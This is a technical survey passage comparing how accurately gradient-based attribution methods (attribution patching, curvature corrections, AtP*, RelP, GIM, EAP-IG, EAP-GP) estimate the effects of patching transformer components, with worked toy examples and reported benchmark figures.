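The two-neuron example lies outside the range where R is accurate. R is 1, but the true error is 2.2 times the first-order score. The curvature at h1 = 0 is more than seven times the curvature at h1 = 2, which makes α about 2.1, so the bound allows any relative error up to 3.1. R is also 1 when h1 is restored from 0 to 2, but the relative error is then only 0.57. R correctly identifies both estimates as doubtful, but it can't be used to tell which is worse.

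Computing L would require the Hessian at every point on the path, so Zhang and Wang estimated L by sampling three points. The resulting bound on the remainder held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound can fail because sampling can miss the places where the Hessian changes fastest.

R catches most of the bad estimates but also flags many good ones. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, looking for first-order scores that were wrong by more than 50%. An R above 0.3 caught 89% of them but flagged 40% of all the measurements, and only 36% of those flagged were that far off. R did much better after they set aside the quarter with the smallest displacements or the smallest true effects, where a tiny absolute error can be a large relative one.

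It also flagged the GPT-2 head with an exact effect of 0.765 and a first-order score of 0.174. For this head, R was 1.32. The correction raised its score to 0.404 and moved it from 27th to 12th place, while its true rank is seventh. As in the two-neuron example, the correction had the right sign but was too small.

### When the correction overshoots

Zhang and Wang tested the single-step correction on fourteen combinations of model and task. It lowered the average error for the five most important heads in thirteen of the combinations. The table gives the errors for eight combinations as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

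| Model and task | First-order | With curvature term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, John and Mary | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, completing a fact | 51.7% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, completing a fact | 60.8% | 57.0% |

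The correction helped least on factual prompts, where the first-order errors were largest. It worked much better for typical heads, with a median reduction in relative error across prompts of between 72% and 90% in four models. These heads already had small errors, so the improvement barely changed the rankings. Kendall's correlation with the exact ranking went from 0.719 to 0.734 for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts and from 0.568 to 0.567 for GPT-2 on the John and Mary task.

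On Pythia-410M the correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to displacements too large for the Taylor expansion. A curvature term turns the straight-line estimate into a parabola, and a parabola that bends downward eventually turns around. A metric that merely levels off doesn't. We can reproduce this in the two-neuron example by starting with h1 at 0 and h2 at 2 and raising h1 by different amounts:

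| Displacement | Exact effect | First-order | With curvature term |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.053 | 0.068 | 0.051 |
| +1 | 0.086 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| +2 | 0.117 | 0.271 | 0 |
| +3 | 0.129 | 0.406 | −0.203 |

For the smallest step, the correction removes most of the error. At +2 it still helps slightly, but the estimate is zero, so an important neuron looks useless. At +3 the estimate has the wrong sign and a larger error than the first-order score. In general, a correction reduces the error only if it has the right sign and is less than twice as large as the error it should remove. Splitting the displacement into several smaller steps, and recomputing the gradient and curvature at each, keeps the parabola closer to the function it approximates.

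The second-order term can also be zero when the first-order estimate is wrong. The earlier ReLU neuron's summed input rose from −1 to 3, with an exact effect of 0.6 and a first-order score of zero. ReLU is flat around −1, so its second derivative there is also zero. Zhang and Wang's rule flags any component with a score of exactly zero, but adding the second-order term here would leave the estimate at zero. The error bound assumes a smooth metric, so it doesn't apply to ReLU.

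### Curvature inside a neuron and downstream

A neuron's output is a nonlinear function f of its summed input z. Zhang and Wang argue that correcting for the curvature of f is not enough, though it takes almost no computation. In three model families, they found that the curvature of the full metric with respect to z was 2 to 66 times the local curvature f″(z), and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the score with ½·f″(z)·δ² gave errors above 750%. Based on this result, they claim that the error comes mainly from the later network.

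The comparison leaves out a factor, however. With h = f(z) as the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (dM/dh)·f″(z) + (d²M/dh²)·f′(z)².

The neuron's own contribution is f″(z) multiplied by the gradient at its output. That gradient varies greatly between neurons, so omitting it could by itself destroy the correlation. The omission could also explain the 750% error. A correction 2 to 66 times too small couldn't raise the error from about 35% to 750%, so the local correction must have been far too large for at least some neurons. This would happen if the gradient at their outputs were small and the formula left it out.

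Even with the second-order term, scoring a neuron's summed input is less accurate than scoring its output. In Pythia-410M, adding the term lowered the median error for summed inputs from 35.2% to 11.7%, while the first-order score for outputs had an error of only 4.3%. Adding the term for outputs lowered their error only slightly, to 4.0%.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the correction adds little for neurons' outputs in a larger model. In each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B, they applied it to the 256 neurons with the largest first-order scores, out of 14,336. The total error, as a share of the total effect, fell from 1.47% to 1.32% on the John and Mary task, from 1.83% to 1.76% on factual prompts and from 1.40% to 1.03% on subject-verb agreement. Most of the remaining error probably came from the thousands of neurons they left uncorrected. The correction took about 19 seconds per layer,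 compared with 0.3 seconds for the first-order score.

### Why curvature helps more in some settings

The second-order term made little difference to pruning in Laurent and colleagues' study, moderately improved Molchanov and colleagues' rankings, and removed most of the error for typical heads in Zhang and Wang's tests. The explanation below is an inference, because none of these studies varied the possible causes one at a time.

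The most likely cause is the size of the displacement, because the curvature term grows faster than the first-order term as the displacement gets larger. Deleting one small weight is a tiny change, removing a feature map is a larger one, and replacing the whole residual stream is larger still. The results mostly follow this order. In Pythia-410M, the curvature term lowered the median error for the residual stream from 45% to 14% but hardly changed the error for single neurons' outputs. *Selection Plateau and a Sparsity-Dependent Hierarchy of Pruning Features* (2026) informally makes a similar argument for pruning, that the first-order term dominates while the total change is small and curvature becomes comparable once pruning removes a large share of the network.

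Zhang and Wang removed one component at a time, so the right correction was that component's own curvature. Laurent and colleagues removed an average of about 66,000 weights per round from VGG11 and added only the diagonal terms, which leave out interactions between those weights. Their small gain therefore doesn't show that the loss has little curvature. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) used the whole Hessian and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

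## Saturated attention, cancelling paths and modified backward passes

The gradient and the curvature term are computed at the same starting point, so both miss most of the effect if the metric is nearly flat there and changes steeply further away. Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, meaning important components with scores near zero. They found two sources in language models, saturated attention and paths whose effects almost cancel, and changed attribution patching to deal with both. They call the result AtP\*. Other researchers have changed the rules of the backward pass.

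### A saturated softmax

The product of a query and a key is an attention score, and softmax turns a head's scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose only two tokens compete, and let x be the first token's score minus the second's. The first token's weight is then the sigmoid function

σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

At x = 6, the first token gets 99.75% of the attention, and the slope σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)) is only 0.0025. Suppose the query from a contrasting prompt would lower x to −2, where the weight is 0.119. Patching in that query lowers the first token's weight by 0.878. The gradient estimate of the change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.020, about 45 times too small.

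The second derivative at x = 6 is also about −0.0025. The second-order term adds ½ × (−0.0025) × 64 = −0.079, so the corrected estimate is still a ninth of the true change. The first-order estimate happens to work well for patching in the opposite direction, where the slope of 0.105 at x = −2 gives a predicted rise of 0.840 and the true rise is 0.878. But if the two prompts put x at 6 and −6, the curve is nearly flat at both points and the score is tiny in either direction.

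Kramár and colleagues compute the change in attention exactly and linearise only what comes after it. Suppose the logit difference rises by 3 for each unit of attention on the first token, and attention on the second token has no effect. The ordinary score for the query multiplies the linear estimate of the change in attention by this slope, giving −0.020 × 3 = −0.06. The corrected score uses the actual change, giving −0.878 × 3 = −2.63, which is exact if the later layers respond linearly.

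For queries, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on both prompts, storing the queries from the contrasting prompt and the keys and attention weights from the current one.
2. Combine the contrasting queries with the current keys and apply softmax, which gives the patched attention weights.
3. Subtract the current weights and multiply the difference by the gradient with respect to the weights.

Keys are harder because one key affects the attention of every later token. A prompt of T tokens has T keys to patch. Each key affects up to T queries, and each query has up to T attention weights, so a direct calculation takes on the order of T³ steps. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the order of T² by using a property of softmax. Changing one key changes only one score per query, so the other weights stay in the same proportion to one another. If the patched token's weight is p, its log-odds,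 log(p/(1 − p)), change by the same amount as its score.

For example, if the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a patched key lowers the first score by log 3, the first token's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, so its weight becomes 0.33. The other two tokens share the remaining 0.67, still in a 3:1 ratio, at 0.50 and 0.17. Applying this correction to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

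In 2024, Kramár and colleagues tested the repair on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a contrasting prompt about Beijing. The repair removed most of the false negatives among attention components. Many of these were queries and keys that shift attention a lot when patched, which fits the explanation that saturation hid them. The test compared ranks, so it doesn't show how accurate the repaired values are.

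### Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel

Removing a component can affect the model's output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later heads and MLPs compute. The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. If these have opposite signs and similar sizes, a modest error in estimating one can be nearly as large as the total.

Kramár and colleagues checked for cancellation between direct and indirect effects by dividing the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect. They measured this ratio for the neurons in Pythia-12B that were the worst false negatives and that their second repair moved up most. Two of them had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, while the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. Suppose the total effect is 1 and the direct effect is 5.35, with the same sign. The indirect effect is then −4.35.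 If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 20%, giving −5.22, the estimated total is 0.13 instead of 1. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of only 8% in the indirect effect has about the same result.

Their repair, GradDrop, computes several scores, each of which leaves out some of the paths:

1. Choose a layer and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. This removes every path through the layer and keeps the others.
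2. Compute the first-order score of every component from this altered gradient.
3. Repeat for each of the model's L layers.
4. Average the absolute values of the L scores and multiply by L/(L − 1).

The last factor makes up for the component's own layer, where the score is always zero because no path is left. Suppose a model has five layers, the neuron above is in layer 1, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 3:

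| Layer left out | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 5.35 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.13 |

The average is 1.15, and multiplying by 5/4 gives 1.4. The neuron now ranks high, but 1.4 doesn't estimate its effect in the way a Taylor term does. The result also depends on the number of layers. With 36 layers, as in Pythia-12B, only one of the 35 non-zero scores would be 5.35, and GradDrop would give 0.28, about twice the ordinary score. A component with only a direct effect keeps its ordinary score at any depth.

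A third neuron whose score GradDrop improved had a ratio of 0 because it had no direct effect. Neurons at earlier token positions never have a direct effect, since the answer is read off at the last position. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects therefore can't explain this neuron's low score. Two indirect paths may have cancelled instead, and GradDrop can also reveal that kind of cancellation if the paths pass through different layers.

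Three neurons on one pair of prompts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. GradDrop also requires a backward pass for every layer, or about half as many passes if intermediate results are reused. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because whether paths cancel tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both repairs for a single pair of prompts. For a larger set, they recommend only the query-key repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

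### Local repairs and the later network

Zhang and Wang argue that repairs like these are incomplete because they address only the nonlinearity at the component itself. Their evidence is that a neuron's own curvature hardly correlates with the curvature of the full metric. This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of the query-key repair, because Zhang and Wang didn't measure queries or keys, which have a softmax immediately after them. A head's output comes after its softmax and enters the residual stream through a linear step, so all the nonlinearity that affects its score is in the later network.

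The query-key repair also doesn't use local curvature. It recomputes the softmax, which in the sigmoid example recovers all of the change in attention, while adding the curvature term recovers a ninth of it. Similarly, scoring a neuron's output instead of its summed input uses the exact change in the output and linearises only the later network. Scoring the output greatly reduced the error in Zhang and Wang's measurements.

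Zhang and Wang also tested AtP\* on 20 prompts. It lowered the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, and for neurons' summed inputs from 35.2% to 33.8%. These results may be weak evidence about the original method, because Zhang and Wang had to write their own version. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components "whose activation region changes under perturbation", which is not what Kramár and colleagues do. The original query-key repair also changes only query and key scores, so it can't explain an improvement for heads' outputs.

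### Relevance propagation and RelP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from research on which parts of an input, such as the pixels of a picture, account for a network's answer. It starts with the metric's value at the output and works backward, dividing that value among the components of each layer while keeping the total constant. Each component's share is its relevance. For example, if a unit adds contributions of 6 and −2 and has a relevance of 4, the simplest rule passes 6 back to the first contributor and −2 to the second.

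A component's relevance equals its activation a multiplied by a propagation coefficient ρ, which takes the place of the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put this coefficient into the formula for attribution patching:

(a′ − a)ᵀρ,

where a′ is the activation on the contrasting prompt. The procedure still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For linear layers, they use the simplest rule, which leaves the gradient as it is. They change the backward pass for three other operations.

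Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard spread before it enters each head or MLP. RelP treats the divisor as a constant in the backward pass, which can make the first-order score more accurate. Suppose a layer divides a vector of two numbers by its length, and the metric is the first result minus the second. Patching changes the vector from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so the metric falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2. Raising the first number slightly makes the original vector longer without changing its direction, so the metric stays the same and the gradient for that number is zero. The second number's gradient is −0.1. The first-order score is therefore −1, half the true change. With the divisor fixed at 10, the gradients are 0.1 and −0.1 and the score is −2, which is exact because the two vectors have the same length. Nanda had already recommended this change for large components,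 and Kramár and colleagues thought it would probably help but left testing it to others.

RelP also changes the rule for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant, so it replaces the slope with a coefficient equal to the output divided by the input. If x rises from −1 to 3, the output rises by 3.15. The slope at −1 is −0.083, which predicts a fall of 0.33. RelP's coefficient is 0.159, which predicts a rise of 0.63. That has the right sign but is about a fifth of the actual rise.

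The last change applies to models whose MLPs multiply two signals, one of which acts as a gate. The gradient estimate adds the effects of changing each factor separately, so it double-counts when both go to zero. In the earlier product of 2 and 3, the estimate was −12 when the true change was −6. RelP halves the gradient, which gives −6. But halving is only right when the patch sets both factors to zero. If a patch doubles both factors, the product rises by 18, while the gradient estimate is 12 and the halved estimate is 6.

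Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both scores with activation patching on 100 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts in eight models. The table gives Pearson correlations for five of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
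| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP helps most with MLP outputs and the residual stream, where displacements are large and layer normalisation matters most. For attention outputs, it usually improved little on attribution patching, and in GPT-2 small it did slightly worse. Agreement was weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, but one model isn't enough to show that model size is the cause. As with the earlier pruning results, a high Pearson correlation doesn't mean that the estimated magnitudes are right.

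The experiments also don't show whether RelP can handle saturated attention. LRP's rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use it. The rule would be useless for queries and keys anyway, because they affect the metric only through the attention weights and so would all score zero.

### GIM and attention that compensates

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another reason for small gradients at a softmax, called attention self-repair. Suppose two tokens each get half of a head's attention and carry the same information. If a patch lowers one token's score, softmax moves the attention to the other, and the head's output stays the same.

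Let sₖ be the attention weight of token k and gₖ the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to token j's attention score is

sⱼ · Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where the sum runs over the other tokens. If the tokens with large weights all have the same g, their terms are zero. Only tokens with small weights contribute, so the total is small even if each g is large.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes three rules in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass alone:

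| Operation | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | divisor held constant | divisor held constant |
| GELU and similar functions | output divided by input | ordinary slope |
| Gated product in an MLP | halved | halved |
| Query times key | ordinary gradient | halved |
| Attention weight times value | ordinary gradient | halved |
| Softmax | ordinary gradient | recomputed at temperature 2 |

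Recomputing the softmax at temperature 2 halves the attention scores before normalizing, which evens out the weights. For example, three tokens might have weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, where the first two carry the same information and the third carries none. The first token's gradient depends on the product of its weight and the third token's, which is 0.005. At temperature 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the product rises to 0.031, so each of the two equivalent tokens masks the other's importance less.

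Under saturation, the gradient can be small even when activation patching shows a large effect, as when patching a query moves attention from 99.75% to 12%. In self-repair between two equivalent tokens, activation patching also shows almost no effect from changing one score, so the small gradient is correct. GIM is instead meant to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. Its treatment of layer normalisation has a similar purpose. Removing a component shrinks the divisor and amplifies everything that remains, and Edin and colleagues want to exclude this compensation, although it is part of the exact removal effect.

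They tested the softmax rule against the joint effect of ablating the two largest attention scores, in cases they had identified as self-repair. In Llama-3.2-1B, the rule came closer than the ordinary gradient did. They found self-repair in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. They acknowledge that GIM assumes a patch changes all the interacting scores, and that halving is too coarse when a component affects one factor of a product more than the other.

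Zhang and Wang compared GIM with activation patching of single components and got mixed results. In the 20-prompt test on Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6% and the error for neurons' summed inputs from 35.2% to 31.4%. But for the five most important heads, it was less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the John and Mary task, the error for these heads rose from 18% with attribution patching to 55% with GIM in GPT-2, and from 20% to 31% in Llama-3.1-8B. The exception was GPT-2 on the greater-than task, where the error fell from 44% to 41%. Zhang and Wang mention only GIM's softmax rule, so it is unclear whether the version they tested included all three of GIM's changes. GIM does much better when researchers judge it by the circuits it finds, which involves removing many components at once.

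### Relevance as a pruning score

If the replacement value is zero, RelP's score is −aᵀρ, the component's relevance with the sign reversed. Pruning by relevance predates RelP. In *Pruning by Explaining* (2019), Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues removed the weights or filters with the lowest relevance from image classifiers they had adapted to new tasks. With retraining, this worked about as well as, or better than, existing criteria. It had a clear advantage when they had very few images of the new task and didn't retrain.

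In a plain ReLU network, the simplest relevance rule gives exactly the Taylor score, activation times gradient, because ReLU's output divided by its input equals its slope, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Any advantage of relevance over Molchanov and colleagues' score must therefore come from other rules or from how the scores are combined over images.

One such rule, the γ-rule, gives positive contributions extra weight. With γ = 1, it doubles the 6 in the earlier example, so the contributions become 12 and −2. It then splits the unit's relevance of 4 in that proportion, into 4.8 and −0.8 instead of 6 and −2. Another, the ε-rule, reduces noise by adding a small constant to the total that it divides the contributions by. Without that constant, contributions of 6 and −5.9, which total only 0.1, would each receive about 60 times the unit's relevance, with opposite signs.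 More stable scores could plausibly help when there are only a few images to average over.

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues extended relevance to the individual weights of language models in *Attribution-Guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (2025). They use the same score for three purposes, computing it on different reference text for each. Removing the weights with the lowest relevance on general text makes the model smaller. Keeping only the weights with high relevance on a particular task gives a circuit for that task. To correct a model, they remove weights that are relevant to an unwanted behaviour, such as toxic output.

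### What is lost when the score is not a Taylor term

For a smooth metric, the first-order score becomes accurate as the displacement shrinks. The query-key repair keeps this property because the recomputed change in attention matches the gradient's estimate for a tiny patch. The modified backward passes can lose it. At −1, GELU's slope is negative but RelP's coefficient is positive, so RelP gives the wrong sign for any sufficiently small change. Similarly, when a component affects only one factor of a product, the ordinary gradient gives the exact effect on that product, but the halved gradient gives half of it, however small the change.

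The error also gains a new part. With ρ in place of the gradient g, it is

Δ − ρᵀδ = (g − ρ)ᵀδ + ½·δᵀHδ + remainder.

A modified rule helps when the first part offsets the other two. In the layer normalisation example, the first part is +1 and the other two add up to −1. Adding the curvature term to the modified score could therefore undo the improvement. Zhang and Wang's reliability score doesn't apply here, because it measures only the curvature that the ordinary gradient leaves out.

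The gradient depends only on the function the network computes, but propagation coefficients also depend on how a researcher divides that function into operations and which rule they choose for each. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this choice among RelP's drawbacks. Two researchers could apply relevance propagation to the same model and pair of prompts and get different scores, and only exact removals could show whose were more accurate.

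## Splitting the change into small steps

A Taylor estimate is reliable only close to the point where we take its derivatives. We can stay closer to that point by dividing a large change into smaller ones and recomputing the derivatives along the way, whereas adding a curvature term or modifying the backward pass leaves the change the same size. Pruning researchers remove fewer components per step, but still set each one to zero all at once. Interpretability researchers instead move a component gradually toward its replacement value.

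### Removing fewer weights at a time

Laurent and colleagues ran their 140-round pruning experiment as part of a larger comparison of different numbers of rounds. They either scored the intact network once and removed all the unwanted weights together, or removed the weights over several rounds and recomputed the scores before each one. More rounds greatly reduced the damage to the training loss for the linear criterion, the quadratic criterion and Optimal Brain Damage. With a single round and no other precaution, Optimal Brain Damage diverged in all five runs. Two earlier second-order methods had used only six rounds.

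Recomputing the scores helps only because removals interact. If each weight's effect were independent of the others, the scores of the remaining weights would never change, and 140 rounds would remove the same weights as one. In the two-neuron example, the first-order score for removing h2 is −0.037 at the start. After h1 is removed, it becomes −0.271, because the metric is steeper there. This is closer to the exact effect of removing h2 at that point (−0.865), but still far from it, because h2 goes from 2 to 0 in one jump.

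Laurent and colleagues also tried penalizing large steps by adding ½λw² to the score of each weight w. Suppose a weight of size 1 has a score of 0.010 and a weight of size 0.1 has a score of 0.012. Without the penalty, the method removes the large weight first. With λ = 0.01, the scores become 0.015 and 0.01205, so it removes the small weight first. The reason for the penalty is that low scores are less reliable for large weights, whose removal takes the network further from the point where the Taylor expansion holds. If λ is very large, the method simply removes the smallest weights.

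The penalty helped more on the two photograph classifiers than on the small digit network. Laurent and colleagues suggest this is because the digit network has only 260,000 weights, against VGG11's 9.7 million, so each of its 140 rounds was already a small step. The results given earlier for 140 rounds use the best λ for each network and criterion, so they reflect some tuning as well as the quality of the scores.

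The number of weights removed in each round also matters. Suppose a researcher wants to keep 4.4% of VGG11's weights after 14 rounds. With equal steps, every round removes about 660,000 weights, which is 7% of the network in the first round but 61% of what is left in the last. With exponential steps, every round removes 20% of the remaining weights, so the number removed falls from about 1.9 million in the first round to about 110,000 in the last. Exponential steps kept the length of the displacement more even from round to round. Equal steps needed roughly ten times as many rounds to preserve the loss equally well. With 140 rounds, exponential steps no longer had an advantage.

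### Averaging the gradient along a path

For a single component, the gradual version of removal is exact in principle. Let the component move in a straight line from its current value a to a + δ, and let t be the fraction of the way it has gone. By the chain rule, the metric changes at the rate ∇M(a + tδ)ᵀδ. Adding up this rate over the whole path gives the total change:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = δᵀ ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt.

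The right-hand side is the integrated-gradients score, which is the displacement multiplied by the average gradient along the path. It has no remainder for any size of δ, even if the metric has kinks, as long as the metric doesn't jump. The earlier ReLU neuron had a first-order score of zero. Along its path from −1 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first quarter and 0.2 for the rest, so the average is 0.15. Multiplying by the displacement of 4 gives 0.6, the exact effect.

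A computer has to approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a few points. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass with only this component moved, so integrated gradients for one component take more computation than measuring the exact effect, which takes a single forward pass. They can show where along the path the metric changes, but they save time only if each pass is used for many components.

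### Where to take the gradient

If we can compute only one gradient, the start of the path is usually a poor place to compute it. The table shows estimates for changing h1 from 2 to 0 in the two-neuron example.

| Gradients taken at | Estimate |
|---|---|
| h1 = 2 (start) | −0.037 |
| h1 = 1 (midpoint) | −0.100 |
| h1 = 2 and 1 (start of each half) | −0.068 |
| h1 = 1.5 and 0.5 (midpoint of each half) | −0.112 |
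| Exact effect | −0.117 |

One gradient taken at the midpoint is more accurate than two gradients, one taken at the start of each half. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove the general result behind this in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Relative to the midpoint, the ends of the path lie at +½δ and −½δ. The curvature term depends on the square of the displacement, so it is the same at both ends and cancels when we subtract the value at one end from the value at the other. The first omitted term is therefore third-order. In one dimension, it is f‴δ³/24, where f‴ is the third derivative at the midpoint.

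For the earlier function x³, the slope at the midpoint between 2 and 0 is 3. This predicts a change of −6, much closer to the exact −8 than the −24 predicted by the slope at the start.

Attribution patching takes its gradient at the start of the path, but averaging over both patching directions can remove some of the resulting error. If a test set contains every pair of prompts in both orders, the start of one path is the end of the other, so the average uses the gradients at both ends. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the error of this two-ended estimate is about twice as large as the midpoint estimate's and has the opposite sign. Adding a third of the two-ended estimate to two thirds of the midpoint estimate therefore cancels most of both errors. In the two-neuron example, the two-ended estimate is −0.154 and the midpoint estimate is −0.100. Their combination is −0.1176, compared with an exact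 effect of −0.1170.

This works only if the rest of the network computes the same function in both directions. That holds for the last state before the output, or when a patch replaces every position of a layer. It doesn't hold for a single attention head, because the components around it have different values on the two prompts.

The gradient at the midpoint can also give a poor estimate. In the earlier attention example, where the score difference x fell from 6 to −2, the midpoint gradient gives an estimated change in attention of −0.840, and the true change is −0.878. But if x falls from 6 to −6, the midpoint is at the steepest part of the curve and the estimate is −3, even though attention can't change by more than 1. Using five evenly spaced midpoint gradients for the same change gives −1.005, close to the true −0.995.

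### Moving the whole input together

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found a way to make each pass serve every edge. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the two prompts at the model's input:

1. Run both prompts and store every component's output.
2. Mix the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions. With five steps, the mixtures are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean.
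3. Run a forward and a backward pass on each mixture, and average the gradients at each component's input.
4. For each edge, multiply this average by the difference between the sending component's outputs on the two prompts.

Five steps take about five times as long as plain edge attribution patching, however many edges there are. The method also works with KL divergence, for which plain edge attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero. Only the fully clean mixture has a zero gradient, so the other four still contribute to the scores.

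The score no longer equals the exact effect of an edge, even with infinitely many steps. Measuring the exact effect requires changing one edge and leaving everything else as it was, but EAP-IG takes each gradient after everything else has changed too. In the two-neuron example, moving h1 and h2 to zero together gives each an integrated-gradients score of −0.491. These scores add up to the exact effect of removing both neurons (−0.982), but removing h1 alone has an effect of −0.117.

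EAP-IG also departs from a true path integral because its last step multiplies by the straight-line difference between a component's outputs at the two ends, although the output generally follows a curve as the embeddings blend. Interpolating the components' outputs instead of the embeddings avoids this. Hanna and colleagues found that a method of this kind performed about as well as EAP-IG, but its running time grew with the number of layers.

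Later papers don't always distinguish the versions. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, used EAP-IG with five steps but wrote its formula as a path for each component's own activation, which would be exact in the limit of many small steps. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) correctly describes the path between the two inputs and uses the method to overcome saturation. A blended input can move a component out of a flat region, but this doesn't make the score an accurate estimate of that component's separate effect.

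Hanna and colleagues compared the scores with exact patching in GPT-2 small on six tasks. EAP-IG didn't consistently have a lower total error than plain edge attribution patching, and the difference between the methods was tiny compared with the errors. EAP-IG's scores had a higher Pearson correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task. But plain edge attribution patching ranked the full set of edges more accurately by Kendall's correlation. EAP-IG's ranking was generally closer to the exact ranking only for about the top 50 edges.

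A few edges at the top of the ranking can make a large difference to a circuit. On subject-verb agreement, plain edge attribution patching missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the task depends on. Its circuits of 100 and 200 edges also contained many heads with no incoming edges, and removing those heads left the circuits empty. EAP-IG gave the missing edge a high score.

### Choosing a path that avoids flat regions

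Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argued that a straight path still wastes steps. For one edge on the John and Mary task, they found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. Their method chooses the path as it goes. At each point, it steps in the direction that most quickly reduces the distance between the model's output and its output at the replacement value. It then averages the gradients at the points it visited and multiplies the average by the straight-line displacement.

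The metric really doesn't change along flat stretches, so a correct average has to include them. However, a few widely spaced points might miss the steep part. If a path avoids the flat parts but the score still multiplies by the full displacement, the score can greatly overestimate the effect. In the attention example with x falling from 6 to −6, gradients taken only near the steepest point would again predict a change of almost −3.

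A curved path can give the exact effect, but only if each gradient is multiplied by the small step taken at that point and the path ends at the replacement value. EAP-GP instead multiplies each gradient by the straight-line displacement. It also gives every step the same length, so the path may not end at the replacement value. Its score is better seen as a heuristic for finding important edges than as a more accurate integral.

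As a heuristic, it did well. Zhang, Dong and colleagues built circuits from 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges and measured their faithfulness:

| Method | John and Mary | Greater-than | Time, John and Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 seconds |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 seconds |
| EAP-GP, 5 steps | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 seconds |

EAP-GP takes nearly five times as long as EAP-IG because it needs another forward and backward pass to find each new point. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse. Zhang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the path starts to oscillate where the gradients become small. They didn't compare individual scores with exact effects, so the gain in faithfulness doesn't show that the scores became more accurate.

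### Several Hessian steps

Zhang and Wang split a component's change into K equal steps and apply the second-order estimate to each. At the start of every step, they recompute the gradient g and the Hessian H and add

gᵀδ/K + δᵀHδ/(2K²)

to the total. Under their earlier smoothness assumption, the remainder for one step is at most L(‖δ‖/K)³/6. There are K steps, so the total error is at most L‖δ‖³/(6K²). Doubling the number of steps divides this bound by four. In the two-neuron example, one step gives −0.073, two give −0.102 and five give −0.114.

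The table compares five Hessian steps with integrated gradients computed separately for each attention head at ten points, using the same top-five error as before.

| Model and task | First-order | Five Hessian steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, John and Mary | 14.8% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 3.5% | not run |
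| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, completing a fact | 51.7% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, completing a fact | 60.8% | 56.9% | not run |

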